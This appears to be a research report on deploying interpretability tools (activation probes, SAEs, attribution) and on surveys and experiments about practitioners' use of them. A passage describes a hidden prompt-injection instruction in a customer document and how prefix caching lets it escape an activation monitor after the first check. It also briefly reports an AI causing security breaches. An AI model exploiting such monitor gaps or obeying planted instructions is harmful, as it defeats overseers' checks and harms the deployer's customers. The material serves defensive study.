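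The other problems required careful bookkeeping. The modified server first copies activations to a reserved area of GPU memory so that the model can keep running. A second process moves them to the computer's main memory, and a third separates them by document, labels each with its position, compresses them and writes them to disk. A labeling mistake might not produce an error message, but it would attach activations to the wrong words, and a probe trained on them would learn from false examples.

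On one machine with eight GPUs, the system processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten such machines could finish the job in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours, while a simpler approach would take about a week on the same hardware. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the results and used its features to steer the model as it reasoned. Many companies could afford 480 GPU-hours, but far fewer employ people who can modify an inference server.

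The data also has to be stored. One layer's activations for the 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. A token of English text takes four or five bytes, so the activations are more than 2,000 times as large as the text. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would add 11 terabytes daily for a single layer. It is more practical for most teams to log the text and rerun the model on it when an investigation requires the activations.

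Most deployers don't need to work at Goodfire's scale. Training a sparse autoencoder for a very large model takes billions of tokens, but a probe detects a single property and can often learn it from a few thousand labelled examples. A plugin such as vLLM-Lens can process that many examples in an afternoon.

The training activations should come from the model as the company serves it. Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory, and this slightly changes the activations. *ProbeX*, an open project that tests probes on live vLLM and SGLang servers, compared several kinds of quantisation. Four common kinds did no harm, but a cruder one, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values, badly damaged a probe for private information. Its chance of scoring a positive example above a negative one fell by 23 percentage points. The project's developer also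 devised a check that flagged every damaged probe without new labelled data, but tested it on the same cases that had inspired it.

The last step is to run the detector while the model serves users. The probe's arithmetic is trivial, but reading the activations can slow the model considerably. Ordinary hooks don't work with recorded GPU instructions, so the standard tool turns the recording off. In ProbeX's tests with one request at a time, turning it off made each new token take almost three times as long on vLLM and 76 per cent longer on SGLang. Code that could be recorded along with the other instructions added almost no delay. The 20 per cent slowdown for vLLM-Lens came from a test with many requests at once, where the recording matters less. A team should therefore measure the slowdown on its own traffic.

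A detector that reads a model's activations can take less compute than a second model, if the team reads the activations efficiently. Ko and Chen tested a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The detector uses the model's attention scores, which determine how much information passes between tokens, and added about 1 per cent to the running time. Asking the same model to check the input in a separate call added 9 per cent. Both figures come from a single demonstration with an 8-billion-parameter model.

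### How prefix caching hides activations

Suppose an insurer's chatbot starts every conversation with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. Inference servers use prefix caching to avoid processing those tokens again for each customer. As AWS Neuron's *Tutorial* explains, the server keeps some results from the first request and skips the shared tokens in later ones. The same happens when many requests include the same document, or when each new message in a chat repeats the earlier ones.

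The server saves the results that later tokens need for the attention step. These don't include the layer activations that a probe reads, and the server never recomputes those activations because it skips the shared tokens. A monitor that averages its score over a whole prompt, or looks for the most suspicious token in it, therefore receives activations only for the new part.

ProbeX measured the effect on a set of requests with long shared openings. Monitors that needed tokens from inside the prompt lost 94.4 per cent of their coverage. A probe that reads only the prompt's last token was unaffected, because the server always recomputes that token. The token's activations were practically identical with and without caching. Forcing the server to recompute everything restored the missing activations but cut the number of requests it could handle by more than half. The requests were chosen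 to share most of their text, so a service with more varied traffic would lose less coverage.

Nobody needs to check the insurer's own instructions thousands of times a day, so their missing activations don't matter. But the shared text could also be a customer's document with a hidden instruction to approve every claim. The monitor may raise an alert the first time the chatbot processes that document. If the alert blocks only that request, later requests reuse the cached document and the monitor doesn't check the instruction again.

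A team can reduce the risk by using a last-token probe, though it can detect only what the model still represents at the end of the prompt. The team could also save the monitor's scores alongside the cached results. In models that process text from left to right, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so its score stays valid until the team changes the model or the probe. Either way, somebody has to know about the problem. The monitor would keep running and report nothing unusual, and a test that sends each harmful example only once would not reveal the gap.

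### Who can read the activations

All these methods except some forms of attribution assume that the engineer can run the model. Whether a company can do so depends mostly on how it obtains the model:

| Company | What it can normally see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Weights, activations and training data | Use every method, and retrain the model |
| Deployer running open weights on its own servers | Weights and activations, but often not the training data | Use probes, SAEs, patching and steering, and fine-tune the model |
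| Deployer renting an open-weight model from a hosting company | Text | Monitor text live, and rerun logged conversations on its own copy |
| Deployer renting a closed model | Text, sometimes with the probabilities of the words | Monitor text, vary inputs and test behaviour |

(Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download.)

If the insurer rents a closed model and its chatbot wrongly promises a customer a payout, the engineers can delete sentences from the prompt one at a time until the promise disappears, which is a simple form of attribution. They can also search the logs for similar promises, rewrite the instructions and add a text monitor. But they can't find out whether the model represented the policy's exclusions and ignored them or never represented them.

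If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could rerun the conversation and use probes and patching to investigate that question. It could also train a probe to detect unauthorised promises and run it on every answer. But it would have to operate the servers and maintain the probe.

A deployer that hires a hosting company for an open-weight model can examine its own copy, as Quote's developers did, but that copy may differ in version or quantisation from the one that served the customer.

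Customers of a closed model may benefit from probes that the developer runs. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, calls probe-based safeguards standard practice at the leading AI companies. But a developer is likely to look for general dangers, such as help with weapons, while the insurer is concerned about unauthorised payouts. The insurer could have a small open model read the closed model's answers and train a probe on the small model's activations. This may be an inexpensive way to classify text, but it doesn't show what the closed model computed.

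The limit matters less for many older uses of AI. A bank that trains its own credit-scoring model can inspect it as fully as any developer. For language models, Balsam says the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably, so choosing a model for its accessibility may now mean giving up less quality.

### Buying the work as a product

Companies without specialists can buy some of this work. Goodfire was developing its first platform, Ember, with customers when it published *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Its newer product, Silico, started as an internal tool. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico's AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model and reports the results. Goodfire advertises Silico for debugging failures, checking a model's health during training and finding predictions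 that rest on accidental patterns in the data.

Silico costs $1,000 a month per user, which includes credit for five to ten experiments a week, or very roughly $25 to $45 each. Customers can also use their own computers. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Goodfire's staffed research projects can cost more than a million dollars. Balsam says Silico offers four things that a general coding agent doesn't: infrastructure for very large models, the research judgement that Goodfire's staff have written into its instructions, a record that links each conclusion to its evidence, and the ability to continue a long investigation without losing track.

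For someone who can't modify an inference server, the infrastructure alone could save months of work. But Silico still needs access to the model's internals. Goodfire's page invites companies that train or fine-tune models to apply, and the early users on the podcast fit that description. Prime Intellect is automating the later stages of training, and Baseten is trying to make models run more efficiently. Neither example involves a product team using Silico to oversee a model in daily use, though such customers may exist.

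Silico's users also still need judgement. Balsam recommends that researchers now learn how to debug and when to push back against an agent. In the case of the invasive-species feature, for example, Claude wrote a fluent interpretation based on a wrong label, and a person found the mistake by reading the underlying passages. Silico's record of evidence should make such checks easier, but a customer who reads only the conclusions could make the same mistake faster and with more confidence.

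The market for this expertise is growing fast. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI has considered buying it for at least four times as much, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. These talks are strong evidence that OpenAI wanted help with diagnosis, but developers like OpenAI already have the activations and specialists that most deployers lack.

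## Surveys of and interviews with practitioners

Researchers have asked engineers whether they use interpretability at work, because job advertisements and download counts don't show this. The answers have changed less than the tools have. Since 2019, people in industry have mostly described using feature attribution, either to check a model before release or to justify its decisions to someone else. Very few have described working with activations. The most detailed study of how teams monitor models in use found no team that recorded interpretability results.

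### Early interviews

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), one of the first studies of the subject. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so, who included executives, professors and engineers, described how their organisations used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field.

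Feature attribution was by far the most common method, usually in the form of Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP. The main audience was the engineers who had built the model, who checked before release whether the inputs that mattered most made sense. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the public, partly because the explanations often contradicted experts' judgement and some took too long to compute. In some organisations, explainability was only a formality that senior managers required.

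Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use, five for engineers and three for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. In all eight, the organisation judged its explanations by a mathematical property, such as whether the scores for the inputs add up to the model's output. None of these criteria measures whether people found more faults or made better decisions.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists and machine-learning engineers, at 20 companies. They began with acquaintances who had experience of interpretability and asked them to suggest others, so the sample is weak evidence about companies that had never tried it.

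These interviewees used interpretability at every stage from planning a model to maintaining it. They examined odd cases, ranked inputs by importance and compared versions of a model, often working with a doctor or credit analyst who could spot implausible patterns. One consultant learned most from the fifth or sixth most important input, because the first was usually obvious.

Faults became harder to diagnose once a model was in use, because they could lie anywhere in the surrounding software. One data scientist described the gruelling work of finding out whether the model or the data engineering had caused a problem, and then getting the right people to fix it. An explanation of the model alone would provide only part of the information needed to find the cause.

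Many interviewees also used explanations to win colleagues' trust. A data scientist in banking gave internal auditors plots and tools to help them explain his models to their own superiors. As their trust grew, his team gained more freedom in its choice of models and faced less demand for monitoring. This may have been justified if the explanations were accurate and the auditors could test them. But interpretability work can reduce the oversight of a model as well as improve it, and a survey that counts only the use of explanations would not distinguish between these effects.

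### Signs of a more routine practice

Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. According to *From Discovery to Adoption*, the practitioners had nearly identical difficulties despite their varied tasks. They struggled to frame the question they wanted a method to answer, and practices differed from team to team. The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners and concluded that self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who, whatever their experience, could benefit from regular help with interpretability methods while they work.

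The phrase is based on seven people at one company, so it can't support a claim about the whole industry. It is still a reason to be careful with self-ratings like those ARENA collects.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of change over time. It reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, on subjects including fairness, privacy and explainability. In studies from before 2022, practitioners mostly improvised their interpretability work, with little guidance or support. Since 2023, researchers have more often found companies with explicit goals for explainability, internal audits and staff assigned to design explanations. Practitioners in Germany described formal requirements from regulation, clients and their own companies' risk management. Some teams now adapt SHAP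 and LIME to highlight what a particular audience needs to know.

This looks like the start of interpretability becoming a routine skill, at least for feature attribution. But some of the change may reflect who gets interviewed. Companies now employ specialists in responsible AI, and researchers who seek them out will hear about more organised work. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. It found a shift towards taking AI ethics more seriously, which is much broader than using interpretability.

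Practitioners' skills have also lagged behind the new procedures. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners often lack the expertise or training for responsible AI work, even when that work is their job. A company can therefore require an explanation for every model without having anyone who can tell whether the explanations are right.

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of regular use and dissatisfaction. Between December 2023 and September 2024, they interviewed 15 specialists in explaining models that process text, ten of whom worked in industry. All 15 had used SHAP, LIME or both. One said such methods had helped show why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims. But 11 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

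Most of the interviewees' projects involved sorting texts into categories, such as hate speech or misinformation. The feature attribution methods SHAP and LIME suit that task, but the interviewees considered them impractical for large language models. The habits companies have formed around feature attribution may therefore be of limited help to a team that oversees a chatbot.

### What teams record about models in use

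*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the daily work of oversight. It reports on seven focus groups with 37 people, mostly data scientists and machine-learning engineers, from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Each group mapped one of its systems on a poster and discussed real incidents. The researchers asked neutral questions, such as how an incident had come to light, and did not suggest what information the team might have used.

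From the transcripts they compiled a catalogue of what teams systematically record. It includes:

| What teams record | Focus groups (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Statistics on predictions, such as the share of positive results | 6 |
| Statistics on the inputs that reach the model, such as missing values | 5 |
| Actions taken on the basis of predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales | 4 |
| The model's speed and workload | 3 |
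| A map of how data flows through the system | 2 |

The catalogue contains no feature attribution scores and no activations.

The incidents suggest why teams can manage without them. In six of the seven groups, the main kind of failure was faulty data. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Another spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in its data import system. A team with an automatically generated map of its data flows could quickly see which filter had shrunk its sample. Feature attribution could have shown that a model was relying on a damaged input, but the team would still have needed to trace the damage to its source.

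Attribution seems well suited to identifying which changes in a model's inputs matter. In the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, one organisation could already measure how far each input was drifting from its usual values. It wanted to combine this with a measure of how much each input affected the model, so that it could concentrate on the changes that mattered. The underlying problem remained in the focus groups six years later. Two of them complained of too many false alarms, and one reduced these by acting only when several signals changed together. None of the teams appears to have recorded both an input's drift and its effect on the model, as the earlier organisation had wanted to do.

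Some participants may have run SHAP by hand during an investigation without mentioning it. Leest and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not examine dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. Their framework also describes systems that make predictions from tabular data, so the results are weak evidence about language models. But if attribution were central to how these teams investigate failures, it would probably have come up in seven sessions about actual incidents.

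### A survey that separates attribution from mechanistic interpretability

Most of these studies did not ask about activations. A survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), reported in *Position*, does count mechanistic interpretability separately, but most of its respondents were academics. It asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project and received 43 responses, nine of them from people in industry. The main results exclude nine respondents who used only models simple enough to read directly. The remaining 34 included 24 in academia and six in industry.

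The researchers also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Its answers matched their own in 88 per cent of a small sample of checks. Together the two sets of results show a large gap between what researchers publish on and what the respondents used:

| Method | Respondents who used or studied it (out of 34) | Share of papers mainly about it |
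|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 24 | 18% |
| Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders | 10 | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 4 | 19% |

(Respondents could choose several methods, and a paper could count under more than one.)

The survey counts sparse autoencoders as concept-based explanations, so its categories don't show exactly how many respondents worked with activations. Four of the 34 used mechanistic interpretability and ten used concept-based explanations, which means that between four and 14 worked with activations, depending on how many of the ten used sparse autoencoders. The results also don't show which methods the six respondents in industry used, and all four users of mechanistic interpretability could be academics. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate how common work on activations is in companies.

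Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows, and that people often generate and then discard them. Their survey only partly supports this claim. Fifteen of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, and another 11 said moderately. The researchers caution that people who find explanations useful may be more likely to answer such a survey, and that earlier work has found enthusiasm among people who misunderstood their tools. Both points are reasonable grounds for trusting the survey less, but they don't show that explanations go unused. None of the published questions is about whether an explanation led someone to stop a release or repair a model, which would test the claim directly.

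Eight of the 34 respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of these assumed they were because they matched expectations, and three weren't sure. Fifteen respondents said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. More respondents cited easy implementation or good documentation as a reason for choosing a method (18) than cited rigorous research (ten). Product teams with less time than this mostly academic group may well leave their explanations unchecked too, though no survey here has measured that.

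### Who takes part and what they can report

Almost all of this evidence consists of people describing their own work. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. An engineer may accurately report using SHAP but still misread its charts, as data scientists have done in experiments.

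The samples also overrepresent people and companies interested in the subject. Four of the seven focus groups came from organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Dhaini's team looked for people with experience in explainability and contacted 94 experts to arrange 15 interviews. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included anyone from Asia. Such samples probably overstate how common interpretability is in ordinary companies, but they could understate its use at the leading AI developers, where specialists are few and much of the work is confidential.

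### Objections to adoption and the replies

One of the earliest complaints was poor repeatability. LIME varies the input at random, so two runs can give different reasons for the same decision. The data scientist who had persuaded his bank's auditors with his plots called LIME "highly volatile". He got consistent results from SHAP but doubted that it was good enough, because it is also only an estimate. A team can make LIME repeatable by using the same random numbers each time, but that hides the variation without making the explanation more accurate. Running LIME several times and ignoring any ranking that changes would be more informative.

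Practitioners also differ in their choice of method, and the 24 attribution users in the 2026 survey named 16 techniques. Dhaini's interviewees proposed standard tests, including datasets of human-written reasons for each correct answer. These tests would make methods easier to compare, but a method could fail a comparison with human-written reasons because it correctly showed that the model had used bad ones.

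Practitioners also objected that the methods were hard to use in daily operations. In the 2026 survey, 13 of 34 respondents had trouble fitting a method into their workflow. Interviewees told Dhaini and colleagues that explanations took too much memory and computing time, arrived too late for live use and sometimes depended on unmaintained libraries. They wanted more efficient methods and better-maintained software. A team can also avoid much of the computation by explaining only the cases flagged by a less compute-intensive monitor, since a diagnosis can usually wait a few minutes.

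Speed is no longer the main obstacle to work on activations, thanks to plugins like those IBM and the UK government have published. But the methods may not transfer to everyday traffic. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A circuit that explains how a model completes one type of sentence may not help much in explaining why an agent failed halfway through a long task on an unfamiliar website.

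*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability can identify why a model fails, which lets engineers change only the responsible components. Moshkovitz and colleagues are less confident that explanations currently lead to such repairs, and cite research in which simpler methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. They want researchers to specify who will use an explanation and for what, and then test whether it helps those people do the task. Only about 11 per cent of the conference papers they analysed reported a user study.

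They also respond to the view that the field should keep inventing methods and let theory catch up, as happened with neural networks. They argue that neural networks had clear measures of success, such as more accurate predictions, while research on explanations has no comparable measure. This is a strong point, because a company can compare two fraud detectors by the fraud they catch but has no equally simple way to tell which of two explanations is better unless it measures what people do with them.

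Some teams can use a model that people can read directly, so they don't need to check whether a separate explanation matches the model. Seven of the nine respondents who used only such models said their method had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who used other methods, though these numbers are small. Such models are an option for many credit-scoring systems but not for a general-purpose chatbot.

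Lack of skill remains a barrier even when a method works. Ashtari and colleagues recommend help inside the tools and workflows people already use, and Deng and colleagues report similar calls for mentoring and communities of practice within companies. On this view, a single course would not be enough. Training would also have to differ by role. In the 2020 interviews, loan representatives at a bank wanted explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval. An engineer debugging the same model needs to know whether a faulty data field caused the refusal.

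## Experiments on how people use and misread explanations

Surveys and interviews can show that engineers use explanations, but not whether they read them correctly. Researchers can test this directly by planting a fault in a model, giving people an explanation of the model and counting how many find the fault. The best-known of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024. They mostly concern feature attribution, or models simple enough to read directly, applied to tabular data and images. They are partly out of date, although feature attribution is still the method practitioners most often report using.

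### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists what commonly went wrong in their work. They then built those problems into census data and trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as can happen when someone fills in missing values carelessly. The models' predictions then jumped at age 38, and a chart of age against income showed the spike.

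Eleven people who worked on machine learning at a large technology company explored a dataset and a model, each with one interpretability tool and a printed tutorial. Five had SHAP charts, and six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers asked questions that pointed towards six problems and counted any sign of suspicion as finding one. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present, but only four questioned a spike at age 38 and only one noticed duplicated job categories. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

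A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience tested whether the content of the charts mattered or only their presence. For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, so the content had some effect. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than other participants did, and were about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. No more than 6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant, and about half did not understand them at all.

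Everyone in these two studies had a tool, so the results can't show whether the tools caused the overconfidence. Some participants recommended deployment simply because the model's accuracy looked good, and they might have done the same without any charts.

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison. They divided 119 practitioners among five set-ups, again using census data, and asked them five multiple-choice questions, such as which input they would remove from the model.

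| Set-up | Participants | Correct answers | Average time | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook without an interpretability tool | 25 | 59% | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 44% | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's interactive Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 23 | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 4.7 |

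People with a tool scored 15 to 18 percentage points lower than people without one. The set-up accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy, a fairly large effect for an experiment of this kind. Two of the five answers to each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40 per cent, and the groups with tools scored barely above that. They tended to choose answers that looked obvious from a chart or fitted common beliefs about income, rather than guessing.

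But participants with the ordinary notebook could also get explanations. It included code for calculating how important each input was and a link to software for explaining single predictions, and one of its optional hints contained a chart that the other groups saw automatically. Participants in this group also read more documentation and wrote more code. The experiment therefore mostly compares ready-made explanations with ones that people have to work for. It is stronger evidence of a risk in making explanations convenient than of a problem with interpretability itself.

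### Transparent models and their mistakes

People may fail to notice a model's mistakes even when they can read the model directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula greatly overestimated its price.

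In the first experiment, people who saw the two-part formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions on typical apartments, where doing so would have helped. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. This result appeared in three of the four experiments. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 to 0.4 in the second and fourth, a small to moderate effect.

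The transparent model did help the researchers, who could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms and used this to design the apartment that it would misprice. A company could likewise have analysts study the model to find where it is likely to fail, then show the people who check individual decisions a warning on those cases instead of the whole formula. The experiments don't test this arrangement, and their participants were not professional reviewers.

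### Bugs and unknown shortcuts

Models often learn shortcuts, such as recognising an animal by its usual background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, examined whether attribution helps people notice such faults. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for recognising animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps of the pixels that had influenced it. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The heat maps came from three attribution methods, and the median ratings were:

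| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers mostly gave the faulty models lower ratings. They rejected the model trained with wrong labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, so its low rating is weak evidence that attribution helped. In a separate test, heat maps for the same image from models trained with correct and incorrect labels looked much alike.

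The heat maps were more informative about the model that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, this model received the same median rating as the model without a fault. People can therefore understand a correct explanation and still make the wrong decision.

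Some shortcuts, such as relying on the background in photos of dogs, are easy to anticipate, but engineers often don't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

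The researchers created models with similar faults by adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the same mark to a clean image moved the prediction to that category more than 85 per cent of the time. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would deploy models that recognised dog breeds. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about the possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. They tested three kinds of explanation against predictions alone:

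- heat maps of the influential pixels
- concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as stripes
- lists of the training images that had most influenced the model

None of the explanations helped people who didn't know what to look for. Among people who did know, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. The researchers also found by calculation that heat maps could make the model appear to rely on a shortcut it wasn't using.

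*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents more hopeful evidence that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. However, this evidence comes from scoring the explanation methods, and a person may not notice a difference that the score detects.

An engineer who already suspects the hospital tag can test it more simply than with any of these explanations, by pasting the tag onto clean X-rays and counting how many predictions change. The researchers used this test to confirm that their own models were faulty. An explanation would be most useful for making her suspect the tag in the first place, but the methods did worst at this.

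### When two methods disagree

Even a careful reader has a problem if two methods explain the same prediction differently. Suppose a lender's model calculates an applicant's risk like this:

risk = 3 × missed payments + 2 × recent credit applications + 1 × debt in tens of thousands of dollars

An applicant with one missed payment, one recent application and $50,000 of debt has a risk of 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. The Gradient method scores each input by how much the risk would change if the input rose by one unit. The Input-Gradient method multiplies that score by the input's value.

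| Input | Value | Gradient score | Gradient rank | Input-Gradient score | Input-Gradient rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Recent applications | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Debt | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Gradient ranks debt last and Input-Gradient ranks it first, but both calculations are correct. Gradient measures how sensitive the risk is to each input, while Input-Gradient divides the total of 10 among the inputs. Gradient also depends on the choice of units. If the lender recorded debt in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the applicant and the model's predictions would be the same, and debt's Input-Gradient score would still be 5, but its Gradient score would be 10, which would rank it first.

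Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measure such conflicts in several ways. The simplest is feature agreement, which compares the k most important inputs according to each method:

feature agreement = number of inputs on both lists ÷ k

For the lender's top two inputs, the lists share only missed payments, so feature agreement is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. For the top three, it is 1 because both lists contain every input. Krishna and colleagues therefore also measure rank agreement, the share of inputs that appear in the same position on both lists, which is 0 in this example.

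Researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four real datasets and also found frequent disagreement.

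In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Running several methods is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because an analyst without a sound way to settle a conflict can keep the explanation that matches what they already believed.

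*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control, and proposes training the model to reduce it. This would spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. When the dispute is about one input, it is often better to change that input, rerun the model and see whether the prediction changes.

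### PatchLens and the newer methods

All these experiments tested older methods, so they don't show whether people make better use of mechanistic interpretability. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) write that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability results comes from methods other than mechanistic interpretability. They built PatchLens, a website that lets people without technical training examine a large language model, and tested it in an experiment.

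PatchLens displays the model's activations as a grid of words. Each row is a token of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell shows the token that the activations there come closest to predicting. The user can perform activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. In one example, dragging an activation at layer 20 from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

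The researchers recruited people online who had no formal background in AI, and analysed results from 61 of them. They randomly assigned participants to use either PatchLens with a guided tutorial or Transformer Explainer, an interactive website that teaches how a small language model is built. Everyone then took a 13-question multiple-choice test on how language models produce text, including why a model writes one token at a time and why its confidence doesn't mean it is correct.

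| Result | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 higher. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 2.2 points, so the comparison is inconclusive, though it makes a sizeable advantage for PatchLens unlikely. One question relied on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 points out of 12.

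PatchLens encouraged people to experiment, and they found it less demanding. But they rated their knowledge higher than their test results on six of nine topics, compared with one for the other group. The researchers didn't test this pattern statistically, though it resembles the overconfidence of the data scientists with SHAP charts.

These results tell us little about oversight, because nobody had to find a fault or decide whether to deploy a model. It is also unclear how much either group learned, since nobody took the test before using the tools. An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students better shows how hard it is to draw conclusions. One student gave a model a list of male and female job titles that ended with "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model produced a different word. This was a possible sign of a stereotype, but the student didn't know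 how to test whether it was a general trend. Nine of the ten students who finished the exercise found something potentially interesting, but the group as a whole struggled to design experiments that would generalise.

PatchLens does little to solve this problem, because each patch changes one activation in one pair of prompts. A more useful experiment for companies would give engineers a faulty model and compare those who had probes or an SAE with those who had only transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI agents.

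### Whether training and better interfaces fix misuse

People in these experiments may have misread explanations because they had not been taught properly or because the tools were badly designed. Researchers have tested parts of this hypothesis, with mixed results.

The evidence on training is the weakest. In the 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial, and most still couldn't describe the charts. A short tutorial is evidently not enough, but the study had no group without one, so the tutorial may have helped a little. Survey participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But in the 2024 experiment, experienced people still settled for plausible answers and were only slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious on a chart. Experience is also a poor substitute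 for training, because someone can build models for years without learning what a SHAP score means.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a better outcome. Most of the ten practitioners in its study used a new explanation tool successfully, although they struggled with some of the statistical ideas behind it. The paper recommends including a well-designed tutorial in every interpretability tool, even for experienced users, but it did not compare people with and without a tutorial.

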